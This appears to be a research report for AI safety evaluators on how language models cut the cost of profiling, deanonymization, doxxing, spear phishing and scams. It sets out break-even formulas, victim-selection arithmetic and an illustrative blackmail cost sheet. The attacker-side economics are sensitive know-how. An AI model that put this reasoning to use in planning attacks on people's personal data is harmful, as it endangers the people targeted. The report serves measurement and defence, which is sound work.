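# Measuring how language models change the cost of attacks on personal data

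## Why the cost of an attack matters as well as its accuracy

Criminals, stalkers and harassers use personal information to find, expose or deceive people, or to take their money. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of the reading and writing that these attacks require. Researchers mostly measure the accuracy of such attacks, such as how often a model correctly guesses someone's city from their posts or puts the right name to an anonymous account. But an attacker also has to consider what the work costs and whether the result will be worth it.

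### Practical obscurity

Suppose a school nurse lives in a mid-sized American town. The county property register lists her address, and a brother's wedding announcement names her parents and siblings. Years ago, she posted under a nickname on a forum for people in debt, where she mentioned her dog, her shifts and the street where she grew up. Anyone can read all of this, but nobody has put it together, most likely because it would take a stranger at least an afternoon and the resulting file would be of little use to them.

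Public information that is scattered stays private in effect because collecting it takes effort. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. The phrase comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* (1989), a dispute over a CBS correspondent's request for the FBI's compiled criminal record, or "rap sheet", on the businessman Charles Medico. Arrests and convictions are public events that courts usually document, but 47 states put substantial restrictions on summaries of them. The justices let the FBI withhold the record because they saw a "vast difference" between what a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information" (quoted in Davis, 2001, *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*). The U.S. Department of Justice,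 in *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), then advised federal agencies to apply the same standard to any request for personal information that is already public somewhere.

Davis dislikes the doctrine, which he thinks turns public records into private ones merely because they are hard to find. He repeats a scenario from Harry Hammitt, an expert on freedom-of-information law, in which a news organisation could send reporters to courthouses and police stations around the country, type up what they found, and lawfully own much the same database that the government had to withhold. If Hammitt is right, the law did little to prevent a private dossier on Medico, and the cost of travel was a bigger obstacle.

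Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such barriers "latent structural constraints". These are costs that nobody designed, that result from the state of technology, and that keep people from doing something on a wide scale. Society has often relied on the cost of searching and combining records to protect anonymity, much as it might have relied on a statute. Surden points out that a new technology can remove this cost suddenly, and that policymakers may not have noticed that anything depended on it.

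Hartzog and Selinger, in an essay posted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2013), observe that a determined searcher with the right tools can always get personal data, while the effort puts off less committed people. That effort never protected the nurse from a former husband with a grudge and a week to spend searching, but it did protect her from the far larger number of people who were only slightly curious or slightly greedy.

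### The attacks, and how they scale

Profiling means collecting and combining information about a named person, as in the nurse's file. Deanonymization means finding the real name behind a pseudonym, such as her forum nickname. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two steps, building a profile of the unknown author from their posts and then matching that profile to a known identity. Doxxing is publishing someone's personal information in order to harass, intimidate or harm them. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same deceptive message, while spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, for instance an email to the nurse about next week's shifts that appears to come from her manager. Extortion and fraud use personal data to get money. A blackmailer might threaten to show the old forum posts to her employer, and a fraudster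 might use the name of her childhood street to get past her bank's security questions.

Leakage of a model's training data is a different problem. Models memorise parts of the text they are trained on, and researchers have got them to reproduce names, addresses and phone numbers. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates this risk from malicious use, in which an attacker uses a model for profiling or social engineering (manipulating people into giving something up). Leaked data comes from the model itself, so developers can partly address the problem through how they train it. In the attacks on the nurse, the information is on the open web or in a stolen database, and the attacker uses the model to research or deceive people, which would be possible even if the model had memorised nothing about anyone.

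Security economists classify attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, calls an attack scalable when its cost is almost independent of that number, and targeted when each person requires separate effort. Bulk spam is scalable because sending a second million messages adds little to the cost of sending the first, while researching one person is targeted. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, classes spear phishing that draws on knowledge of the victim as targeted, along with guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. Effort spent on a single victim pays only when that victim is unusually valuable, which helps explain why nearly everyone receives spam but hardly anyone has a private investigator looking into them.

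Most of the attacks on the nurse have been targeted. A language model does not make them scalable in the strict sense, because the cost still grows with the number of victims. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile they tried to identify, so twice as many profiles would cost roughly twice as much. But software now does the work for each victim, and at a few dollars per person an attacker can begin to use targeted attacks on long lists of people, much as a spammer uses bulk email.

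### What a language model agent does

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search, that it can use repeatedly without a person directing each step. In a deanonymization attempt, the attacker gives the agent a description of the unknown person. The agent searches the web, reads the results, and draws inferences from them. For example, night shifts and a complaint about a particular bus line may narrow the field to one hospital. The agent then records its candidates, writes a new query, and repeats the process until one candidate fits the details or it gives up. The same loop produces a dossier in profiling and a message in spear phishing. The attacker usually pays by the amount of text the model reads and writes, so longer searches cost more, even when they fail.

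A patient person could do all of this. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the signals their models exploit, and that the models reduce the cost. Their agent did in minutes what could take an investigator hours.

### How accuracy misleads

Two measures describe how accurate an attack is. Suppose an investigator receives 100 forum accounts and names the owners of 67 of them, getting 60 right. Precision, the share of answers that are right, is 60 out of 67, or about 90%. Recall, the share of all targets correctly identified, is 60%. How much each matters depends on the attacker. A blackmailer with thousands of accounts to choose from can tolerate low recall because he can move on to another account, but he wastes whatever he spends pursuing the wrong person. A stalker has only one target, so he cannot move on to another if the attack fails.

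The investigator spends four hours on each account at $25 an hour, so the hundred accounts cost $10,000, or about $167 for each correct name. A model with the same precision and recall costs $2 an account, or $200 in total and $3.33 for each correct name. If a correct name is worth an average of $50 to the blackmailer after his other expenses, he loses $7,000 on the hundred accounts with the investigator and makes $2,800 with the model. The model therefore makes it profitable to attack people who were not worth attacking before, probably including the nurse. An accuracy test would not show this added danger, because the investigator and the model would get the same score.

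Models can differ widely in price but only slightly in accuracy. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) tested four models on inferring personal attributes, such as religion or current location, from records of how people's AI agents had used outside services. Their success rates ranged from 25% to 28%. Running each model on roughly the same 4,000 cases cost from about $46 to about $1,080, and the model with the highest success rate cost $155.

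The opposite error is also possible, because a large gain in accuracy can change very little. *Brokering Safety*, by Sharma, Kadri and Adler, describes how people fleeing abuse try to hide their addresses, and how data brokers, which sell compiled personal information, let an abuser find those addresses with one search and a few dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that a broker charges $3 and is right nine times in ten. A model that is right 99 times in 100 at the same price makes a tenth as many errors, but the cost of a correct address falls only from $3.33 to $3.03. It is hard to imagine that the extra 30 cents deterred any abuser. The change does leave some people worse off, namely those whose entry at the broker was wrong, perhaps because they had just moved. The old method failed completely for them, and an average over all targets hides this. An evaluator who suspects that such a group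 exists should measure it separately.

Greater accuracy can also bring an attacker little benefit if the last step of the attack is the bottleneck. That step, cash-out, turns access, information or trust into money or some other gain, and it is often the hardest. With stolen bank passwords, according to Herley's later paper, the scarce resource is money mules, who accept a transfer that the bank could reverse and send the money on in a form that it cannot. A gang can use each mule only once or twice. If a language model doubled the gang's supply of passwords, the gang would still have the same number of mules and about the same income. Doxxing has no such bottleneck, because the harasser gets what he wants by posting the file. Cheaper searching should therefore increase doxxing more directly than bank fraud.

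Some older estimates of what an attack costs may be out of date. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) reasonably argued at the time that a dog's name might open an occasional bank account, but that learning a million users' dogs' names would cost far more than the names were worth. Whether that is still true depends on how much it now costs to find a dog's name and how many banks still ask for one. We could not learn either from a model's score on a test of guessing dogs' names.

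### Three kinds of uplift

Safety evaluators use the word "uplift" for the help a model gives someone who intends harm, beyond what that person could have done without it. There are three kinds. Capability uplift makes possible an attack that nobody could carry out before. Skill uplift lets someone carry out an attack they previously lacked the skill for. Cost uplift lets someone carry out the same attack for less money.

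Whether an evaluator finds a new capability or a lower cost depends partly on the baseline, meaning the best way to carry out the same attack without the model. When Lermen and colleagues linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles at 99% precision, their method found 45.1% of the targets, while an adaptation of older matching software found 0.1%. That looks like a new capability compared with the software, but much of it looks like something a team of investigators could already do with enough time, now at a lower cost. Attackers have always been able to hire people, so the human baseline is fairer for most attacks on personal data, and most of the uplift measured against it is a reduction in cost.

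The rest of this report measures cost uplift, the factor by which a model lowers the cost per success. Cost per success is total spending divided by the number of targets on whom the attack achieves its aim. Cost uplift is 50 in the blackmail example and 1.1 in the address example. We report it with the dollar costs because whether an attack becomes worthwhile depends on them too. A fiftyfold fall from $167 to about $3 makes the nurse worth attacking, but a fiftyfold fall from $50,000 to $1,000 does not.

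This measure treats skill as a labour cost. Du and colleagues warn that models lower the barrier to entry. A fraudster who writes poor English might now produce a fluent email, for example, or a harasser who has never heard of a property register might get an address from one. Before, either could have paid someone with the skill or spent weeks learning it. If an attacker replaces an investigator who charges $60 an hour with an hour of their own unskilled time and a model's fee, the saving is the value of the skill. This conversion is imperfect, because a teenager with a grudge may not be able to find an accomplice at any wage, and an accomplice may talk to the police. The attacker's costs should therefore include the risk of punishment, though it is much harder to price than an hour of work.

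## Working out when an attack pays

Before anyone used language models for crime, security economists had worked out most of the arithmetic for finding when an attack becomes profitable.

### The break-even value

Suppose an attacker has a list of N people. Trying to attack each of them costs c, whether or not the attempt works. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth V to the attacker. There is also a fixed cost, F, for things like writing software or buying a stolen database, which stays the same however long the list is. The attacker's profit is

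profit = N(pV − c) − F

In the earlier blackmail example, N was 100, p was 0.6, V was $50, F was zero, and c was $100 with the investigator and $2 with the model. Setting the profit to zero and solving for V gives the break-even value, the smallest gain from a successful attack at which attacking pays:

break-even value = (c + F/N) / p

The break-even value is $167 with the investigator and $3.33 with the model. It always equals the cost per success, because both are total spending divided by the expected number of successes. An evaluator who has measured the cost per success therefore knows the break-even value without needing to know what victims are worth.

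Fixed costs matter most when the list is short. If the blackmailer has to pay a programmer $5,000 to set up the model, his break-even value on 100 accounts rises from $3.33 to $87, and he loses $2,200. On 10,000 accounts, the break-even value is only $4.17. He needs at least 179 accounts to recover the $5,000. Once he has spent it, though, attacking any further account is profitable if pV is more than c. So an evaluator should include the fixed cost F when asking whether someone would start such a business, and leave it out when asking whom an established gang would add to its list.

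*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to hacking, where the main fixed cost is finding a flaw in a program. Attackers have mostly ignored programs with few users because there are too few victims to cover that cost. The researchers paid $270 to have a model examine 200 browser extensions with under 1,000 users each, and it found three serious flaws, or $90 per flaw. They thought this was still too expensive for a real attacker, but expected prices to fall.

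Models can also lower the break-even value by reducing c alone. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 people in four groups. The click rate was 54% both in the group that received messages from human experts and in the group whose messages an AI tool had researched and written by itself, so the tool's advantage was its lower cost. A click only benefits the attacker if it leads to something they want, so the p in the formula would be lower than 54%.

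The comparison changes if an attacker already has a profitable method. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. An ordinary scanning program cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300, while language models cost $60 to $100 and found over 600. The average cost of a password therefore rose from half a cent to between 10 and 17 cents, so by the measure of cost uplift the models left the attacker worse off. But a thief who has stolen only one archive cannot get more passwords from it at half a cent each. The researchers calculate that he should switch to a model if a password is worth more than 40 cents to him, assuming that it costs him nothing to weed out false results. When targets are limited, an evaluator should therefore also divide the extra cost by the extra successes.

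### Who is worth individual attention

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares two attackers, Carl, who automates everything, and Klara, who puts effort into each victim. Herley's figures for Carl come from a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If Klara spends an hour on each person at the minimum wage, $2,800 pays for attacks on 386 people. Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people, so Klara has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to match him.

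She can try to do this by succeeding more often. In an experiment that Herley cites, a generic phishing email fooled 16% of people and a targeted one fooled 72%, which is 4.5 times as many. This offsets little of Carl's advantage, so Klara also needs victims who are worth far more than average. She can find them only if value is concentrated in a few people and she can tell who they are. Otherwise, she can do no better than pick at random.

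If a language model cuts Klara's cost per person from $7.25 to 10 cents, her $2,800 covers 28,000 people, but Carl still reaches 12,500 times as many. His campaign earned $0.000008 per email, so making each message 4.5 times as effective would add only about $0.00003. Even a model fee of a tenth of a cent per email would be over 30 times that gain. Models are therefore unlikely to make it worth tailoring advertisements for cheap pills. They matter for attacks with a larger V, where Klara can now afford to target people with far less money than the very rich.

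The argument about dogs' names in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* rests on the fact that an attack on a large group has to pay on average. Suppose, for illustration, that knowing a dog's name opens one bank account in 10,000 and that each opened account yields $2,000. A dog's name is then worth 20 cents on average. A gang that spends $5 of labour on each of a million names empties 100 accounts and loses $4.8 million. Each of those 100 victims could reasonably conclude that the bank's security question was a serious failure, even though the attack as a whole lost money. An attacker can afford to spend at most pV per person, the chance of success times the yield, which is 20 cents here. A model could plausibly bring the cost below that.

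### Choosing victims

Attackers rarely have to choose between attacking everyone and attacking nobody. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a paper from 2012, treats the choice of victims as a problem of classification, much like a doctor's decision about whom to send for surgery. An attacker should go after someone if

P{viable | x} · G > P{non-viable | x} · C

A person is viable if the attacker would gain something by attacking them. The score x summarizes what the attacker can observe about someone, such as their address, employer or bank. P{viable | x} is the probability that a person with that score is viable, and P{non-viable | x} is the probability that they are not. G is the gain from a viable person minus the cost of attacking them, and C is the cost of an attempt that yields nothing. The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected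 loss.

If every attempt costs the same, G equals V − c, C equals c, and the condition reduces to pV > c, as before. Keeping G and C separate is still useful because failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. For example, an AI agent may search longest when it fails to find anyone.

Suppose that 1% of people are viable, that each of them yields a net gain (G) of $1,000, and that each wasted attempt costs (C) $20. Out of every 100 people, the attacker gains $1,000 from one and loses $1,980 on the other 99, so attacking everyone loses $9.80 per person. If a wasted attempt costs only $1, the attacker loses $99 instead and makes about $9 per person. Attacking everyone pays whenever the viable share is above C/(G + C), which is 1 in 51 at $20 and 1 in 1,001 at $1.

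An attacker who cannot afford to attack everyone can still attack the people with the highest scores. In one of Herley's cases, a randomly chosen viable person has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time. His method, applied to the example above, gives these results for 1,000 people, of whom 10 are viable:

| | Wasted attempt costs $20 | Wasted attempt costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
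| Profit from attacking everyone | −$9,800 | $9,010 |
| Number attacked if he uses the score | 106 | 648 |
| Viable people among them | 7 | nearly 10 |
| Profit if he uses the score | $5,040 | $9,220 |

Even at $20, the attack is profitable if the attacker uses the score to target only about a tenth of the population. At $1, the most profitable strategy targets nearly two thirds. Only about three of the 542 people this adds are viable. The other 539 or so lose no money, but a stranger has still compiled a file on them or sent them a threat. An evaluation that counted only successful attacks would miss this harm.

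The table leaves out the cost of scoring. Herley's 2014 article assumes that this is small compared with the cost of the attack. That seems doubtful for attacks on personal data, where finding out about people is often most of the work. When each attempt costs $20, scoring turns an unprofitable attack into one that makes $5.04 per person, so the attacker can afford to spend up to that much on scoring each person. When each attempt costs $1, scoring adds only about 21 cents per person, and the attacker might as well skip it. A model can therefore make an attack profitable by lowering the cost of scoring, or by making attempts so cheap that the attacker doesn't need to choose victims.

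The rarer viable people are, the better the score has to be. If one person in 10,000 is viable, the attacker whose attempts cost $20 each needs clues about 196 times as common among viable people as among everyone else. If attempts cost $1, ten times as common is enough. For comparison, the 2014 article gives a ratio of 14.5 for mammograms, which correctly flag about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag 6.5% of healthy women. Doctors achieved that after decades of work on very large numbers of cases. Herley thought an attacker could hardly do as well with rare victims, because the attacker would need many past victims to learn from and could not find them without a good score. A language model might make a fair guess at who is vulnerable without examples of past victims, but an evaluator should test this rather than assume it.

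Cheap attempts also make it easier to learn by trial and error. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attacker has $10,000. At $20 an attempt he can afford 500, and he has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds a victim. If that happened, he could not tell whether he had been unlucky or the idea was bad. At $1 an attempt he can afford 10,000 and should expect about ten victims, with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding none. This could matter as much as the gain in average profit, especially to a beginner who cannot afford a long run of failures.

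The question in the paper's title has a similar answer. Sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but corresponding with those who reply takes days or weeks of work. Most people who have heard of the Nigerian scam delete the message, which suits the scammer because those people would probably have backed out before paying. A more believable email would attract more victims, but also many more people who take up his time and never pay.

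Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that language models would remove this constraint by taking over the correspondence, so that scammers could use subtler stories on a wider range of people. The cost, at least, now looks low enough. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. Models also played the buyers, and all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each. At that price, the scam would cover its model fees if one buyer in about 4,700 paid. A human scammer who earned $3 an hour and spent ten minutes on each buyer would need one in 140. These figures leave out the cost of fake accounts and the risk of arrest, and simulated buyers are a poor guide to how often real people pay. Still, at 1.5 cents a conversation,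 a scammer has little reason to scare off sceptics.

### How the pool of victims grows

A few people are worth a great deal to an attacker and most are worth little, but so far we have treated all viable people as worth the same amount. A common way to describe this variation is a Pareto tail, in which the share of people worth more than v is proportional to v^−α. The larger the exponent α, the faster people become scarcer as v rises. People worth at least $100 are about three times as common as people worth at least $1,000 if α is 0.5, ten times as common if α is 1, and about 32 times as common if α is 1.5.

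If a model divides the break-even value by k, the number of people worth attacking therefore grows by a factor of k^α:

| Fall in break-even value (k) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.2 | 5 | 11 |
| 18 times | 4.2 | 18 | 76 |
| 50 times | 7.1 | 50 | 354 |

If 100 people in a town of 100,000 are worth attacking when the break-even value is $900, an 18-fold fall to $50 raises that number to about 420, 1,800 or 7,600, depending on α. The number can't exceed the town's population. If 5,000 people were worth attacking at $900, an α of 1.5 would give about 382,000, which means that everyone in the town would be worth attacking at $50.

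Large values of k are realistic. Carlini and colleagues also gave a model the emails of each of about 150 Enron employees, and it correctly worked out that one of them was having an affair with a colleague. Only one model could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. If that affair was the only secret worth money, a blackmailer would have needed to extort several thousand dollars from him to break even. But the researchers found that a newer model spotted passwords better than the original GPT-4, for less than a hundredth of the price. A similar fall in price for the blackmail task would bring the break-even value down to tens of dollars, not counting the cost of stealing the emails and collecting the money.

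*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) predicts that the pool will grow in the same way for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Average payouts had passed $2 million, and gangs preferred large organisations. The researchers built a prototype that used a language model to run the whole attack for about $0.70 in fees, and they argue that smaller victims would become profitable. They are probably right that the pool will grow, but the $0.70 covers only the model's fees. An evaluator who used it as the full cost per target would greatly overestimate the size of the pool.

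This calculation is weak because α is rarely known. Figures for wealth are a poor substitute, because a rich person is not necessarily a viable target. Herley points out that the people on the *Forbes* list are easy to identify, but attacking them is not a sure way to make money. Even for wealth, a small change in α can greatly change the share of people above the average. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. In a pure Pareto distribution, that share is ((α − 1)/α)^α, which is 1.8% if α is 1.02 but 19% if α is 1.5.

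An evaluator should therefore calculate the pool for several values of α and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a model's developer has decided to act if more than 1,000 people in the town become worth attacking. If the pool starts at 100 people and the break-even value falls 18-fold, the new pool exceeds 1,000 when α is 1 or 1.5 but not when it is 0.5, so it is worth collecting data to estimate α. Two points are enough for a rough estimate. If 1% of people would yield at least $1,000 and 3% would yield at least $250, α is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.8. The two amounts should be close to the old and new break-even values. Real distributions usually flatten at the lower end, so using an α measured among the most valuable victims tends to overestimate how many ordinary people join the pool.

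The rule also assumes that p is the same for everyone and that the attacker can see what each person is worth. If he can't, he has to judge each group by its average, so the pool grows a whole group at a time. In the earlier example with 1% viable people and no score, a rational attacker targets everyone once a wasted attempt costs less than about $10.10, and no one before that.

### Attackers who do not want money

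Stalkers, harassers and governments attack people for reasons that have no market price. Herley mostly leaves them aside in the 2014 article, and leaves the question of whom they are most likely to attack to future research. The formula still works if V stands for the attacker's willingness to pay, which is the most money and effort he would give up for a success. This requires putting a price on time. Carlini and colleagues also treat time and money as interchangeable, though they acknowledge that the two are not perfectly so. An obsessed stalker may put almost no price on an hour of searching, and may even enjoy it.

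Suppose a man would pay up to $5,000 to find his former wife. An investigator charges $500 and has a 60% chance of finding her, so the break-even value is $833 and he goes ahead. If a model offers the same chance for $5, his break-even value falls to about $8. He saves money, but his former wife is in no more danger. She would be in more danger if the model could find her when the investigator could not, so an evaluator concerned with such attackers should focus more on the chance of success, p, than on the cost, c.

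A stranger who is furious about something she wrote online might pay up to $20 to expose her. He wouldn't attack if it cost $833, but he would if it cost $8. There could be thousands of people like him. If willingness to pay has a Pareto tail among people with a grudge, the number of attackers grows by the same k^α rule. Several attackers might pick the same person, so counting only the people worth attacking would understate the harm.

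A government agency is more likely to have a fixed budget and a list of people it is interested in. After paying its fixed costs, it can try as many people as what remains divided by c, and it should expect p times that many successes. With $1 million to unmask anonymous critics, it could investigate 2,000 at $500 each or 200,000 at $5 each. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to be of little help to states, because states already have all the resources they could need. This is convincing for a famous dissident, whom a state would pursue at almost any price, but much less so for somebody who once posted a joke about the president, because no agency could previously afford to investigate everyone who had done that. The agency may still have too few officers to act on what it finds, and the next section deals with bottlenecks of this kind.

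### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula describes one attacker with fixed values of p and V, but a cheap and profitable attack will draw in others. They compete for the same victims and increase the supply of the same stolen goods, so V falls. A pool calculated from an attack's value today is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The history of phishing, discussed later, suggests that the difference can be large.

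Victims and defenders also adapt, which lowers p. Banks stop asking for dogs' names, and people who have read about a scam become more suspicious. Defenders can also plant decoys, which look like viable targets but yield nothing. Herley showed that decoys can be very effective when real victims are rare, because they force attackers to be much more selective and so miss most of the real victims.

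Cheaper attempts weaken this defence. In the example with 1,000 people, if a wasted attempt costs $5, about 1,000 decoys wipe out the profit from attacking everyone, but at $1 it takes about 9,000. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) proposes using AI agents as the decoys. It models a scam as a series of stages, in which the scammer commits more as he becomes more confident that the victim is real. A decoy that survives to a late stage could cost him much more than model fees, for example if a human accomplice has taken over the conversation by then.

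V is usually the hardest quantity to measure. The victim's loss is not a reliable substitute, because it can be very different from the attacker's gain. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the version of Herley's 2014 article published in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how attackers took over the journalist Mat Honan's Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped his devices after several hours' work. The attack hurt Honan badly, but Herley doubts that anyone could have made much money from it. He also warns that widely quoted estimates of losses to cybercrime rest on bad statistics and are wrong by orders of magnitude.

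Attackers do not know V either. Herley imagines an attacker who overestimates the share of viable people by a factor of ten and the gain, relative to the cost of an attempt, by a factor of five. The attacker also believes he can tell viable people from others 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. He does nearly 7,000 times worse than he expected. So some attacks that look profitable will lose money, and some profitable attacks will go untried because nobody has realised that they pay.

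An evaluator often needs only a rough estimate of V, the value of a successful attack. If a model lowers the break-even value from $167 to $3.33, the attack becomes profitable whether a success is worth $10 or $150. The evaluator needs a more precise estimate only when the plausible values of V fall on both sides of $3.33 or of $167.

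## Listing the steps of an attack and what each costs

To calculate an attack's break-even value, an evaluator needs its total cost, but published figures often cover only the part a model performs. The evaluator can find the total by defining the attack, dividing it into steps, and pricing each step with and without the model.

### Defining the attack

The definition should state who the attacker is, what information they start with, and what counts as success. A stranger who has only the nurse's forum nickname must find out who she is, while her former husband already knows her name, her date of birth and where she used to work. An evaluator who started the test from her name would underestimate the stranger's costs.

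In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the attacker as a stranger who knows someone's full name and main affiliation, and success as finding many accurate and sensitive facts about that person. They built an agent to do this and compared it with human experts on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, took 21 minutes and found 96 facts, 93% of them correct, for less than $3 in model fees.

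At $25 an hour, the experts' time comes to $7.60 a person. The model cuts the cost per basic profile by a factor of at least 2.5 and the cost per correct fact by a factor of about 15. The lower figure is more accurate for a blackmailer who needs only an employer's name, and the higher one for a fraudster who has to answer many different security questions. The researchers chose academics because a lot of reliable information about them is online, so the figures may not hold for someone like a school nurse.

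### The six steps

An attack on personal data has up to six steps: choosing targets, collecting data, linking and checking it, making contact, persuading or threatening, and cashing out. The blackmailer from the earlier example chooses targets by reading the forum to find people with something to hide. He collects their posts and any public records that might match. He then links the posts to the nurse and checks that she, and not a colleague, is the author with the dog and the debts. To make contact, he needs an address that reaches her and an account that nobody can trace to him. Finally, he has to threaten her convincingly, answer her replies, and receive the money in a way that she cannot reverse and the police cannot trace.

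Other attacks skip some of these steps. A harasser can post the file without contacting the victim, and a fraudster can buy a stolen customer list instead of collecting the data. An agent may collect and link data in the same loop, and the evaluator can then estimate one cost for both steps.

Fewer people remain at each step. The blackmailer starts with 100 accounts and gets 67 names, of which 60 are right. If 12 of those 60 people pay him, his cost per success is the total he spends on all 100 accounts divided by 12.

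### The cost sheet

For each step, the evaluator should record the cost of labour, model use, search and database access, accounts and infrastructure. Labour is the hours worked, including time spent supervising the model, multiplied by a wage. Failed runs, wrong answers and the risk of punishment also cost money but are easier to overlook.

If an agent spends $1 when it finds the right person and $4 when it doesn't, and it succeeds 60% of the time, each success costs $3.67. An evaluator who averaged only the successful runs would report $1. Failures can add far more on difficult work. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computing tasks, models spent an average of $48 per attempted task, but the cost per solved task ranged from $19 to $838. GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks but also cost the most per solved task, so an attacker with plenty of targets might do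 better with a weaker model.

Checking can cost more than the search. A profile with 96 facts at 93% accuracy contains about seven errors, and the attacker does not know which facts are wrong. At a minute per fact and $25 an hour, checking all 96 would cost $40, compared with less than $3 for the model. Chen and colleagues had to verify about 8,000 facts by hand for one tool, which limited their study to 30 people. A real attacker would check only the facts the attack depends on, so the evaluator should include only the cost of checking those.

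The expected cost of being caught is the probability of punishment multiplied by what the attacker would pay to avoid it. A 1% chance of a punishment that he would pay $50,000 to avoid costs him $500. Both numbers are usually guesses, so the evaluator should give the attack's total cost with and without this item. A model can lower this cost by replacing an accomplice who might talk, or raise it if the provider keeps a record of his requests.

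Here is a cost sheet for the blackmailer's 100 accounts. The figures are invented, but the fees for the investigator and the model are the same as before.

| Step | With the investigator | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing 100 accounts (10 hours) | $250 | $250 |
| Collecting, linking and checking data | $10,000 | $550 |
| Making contact (accounts and phone numbers) | $150 | $150 |
| Threatening 67 people (40 hours) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
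| Cash-out (fees and accomplices) | $600 | $600 |
| Expected cost of being caught | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $12,500 | $3,050 |

The $550 consists of $200 in model fees, $100 for searches and databases, and $250 for ten hours of checking the 67 names. With 12 people paying, the cost per success falls from $1,042 to $254. The cost uplift is therefore about 4, down from 50 when we compared only the investigator's wages with the model's fees.

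The table covers only costs that grow with the number of targets. Fixed costs belong on a separate line. Adding the programmer's $5,000 from the earlier example reduces the uplift to 1.6 for 100 accounts, but for 10,000 accounts the uplift returns to 4. Some costs fall between fixed and per-target costs. For example, an email account might last for 50 threats before the provider closes it, so the attacker pays for a new one every 50 targets.

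### The bottleneck formula

The uplift is so much smaller for the whole attack because the model makes only some of the steps cheaper. Let C be the cost of the attack without the model, and let s be the share of C that goes on steps the model makes cheaper. If the model cuts the cost of those steps by a factor of k, they now cost sC/k. The other steps still cost (1 − s)C. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

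reduction in total cost = C / ((1 − s)C + sC/k) = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. In the blackmail example, s is $10,000 out of $12,500, or 0.8, and k is $10,000 divided by $550, or about 18. The formula gives 1/(0.2 + 0.044), so the attack becomes about four times cheaper. Even if the research cost nothing, the blackmailer would still spend $2,500 on everything else, so the attack can't become more than five times cheaper.

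| Share of cost affected (s) | k = 5 | k = 18 | k = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 20 |

When s is 0.5, even a perfect model can cut the cost of the attack by only half. A gang that is short of money mules, or a spammer who struggles to get paid, is probably in this situation. For doxxing, research is nearly all of the work, so s is close to 1 and the cost of the whole attack falls by almost the full factor k.

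A model can reduce the cost of an attack more by taking over another step than by doing the same steps for less. If the blackmailer's research became ten times cheaper again, the reduction would rise only from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold. If the model instead handled the threats as well, at the same 18-fold saving, s would rise to 0.88 and the reduction to 5.9-fold. Evaluators testing a new model should therefore look for steps it can perform that earlier models could not.

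If the model affects each step differently, the evaluator can divide each step's share of the old cost by k, the factor by which the model reduces that step's cost, and add up the results. One divided by this sum is the factor by which the model reduces the cost of the whole attack. For a step that becomes more expensive, such as checking, k is less than 1.

The limit of five applies to total spending. If the model also raises the number of successes, the evaluator has to multiply the reduction in spending by the factor by which successes rose to get the cost uplift. With 15 people paying instead of 12, for example, the uplift would be 5.1. The formula holds only if the attacker can always buy more of whatever is scarce. A gang that cannot recruit another mule at any price gains less than the formula predicts.

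### How falling model prices date an estimate

Model fees change quickly, so any estimate that includes them needs a date. The rate of change depends on what one measures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a set of very difficult science questions fell from about $0.30 a question in early 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a similar method on data from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year.

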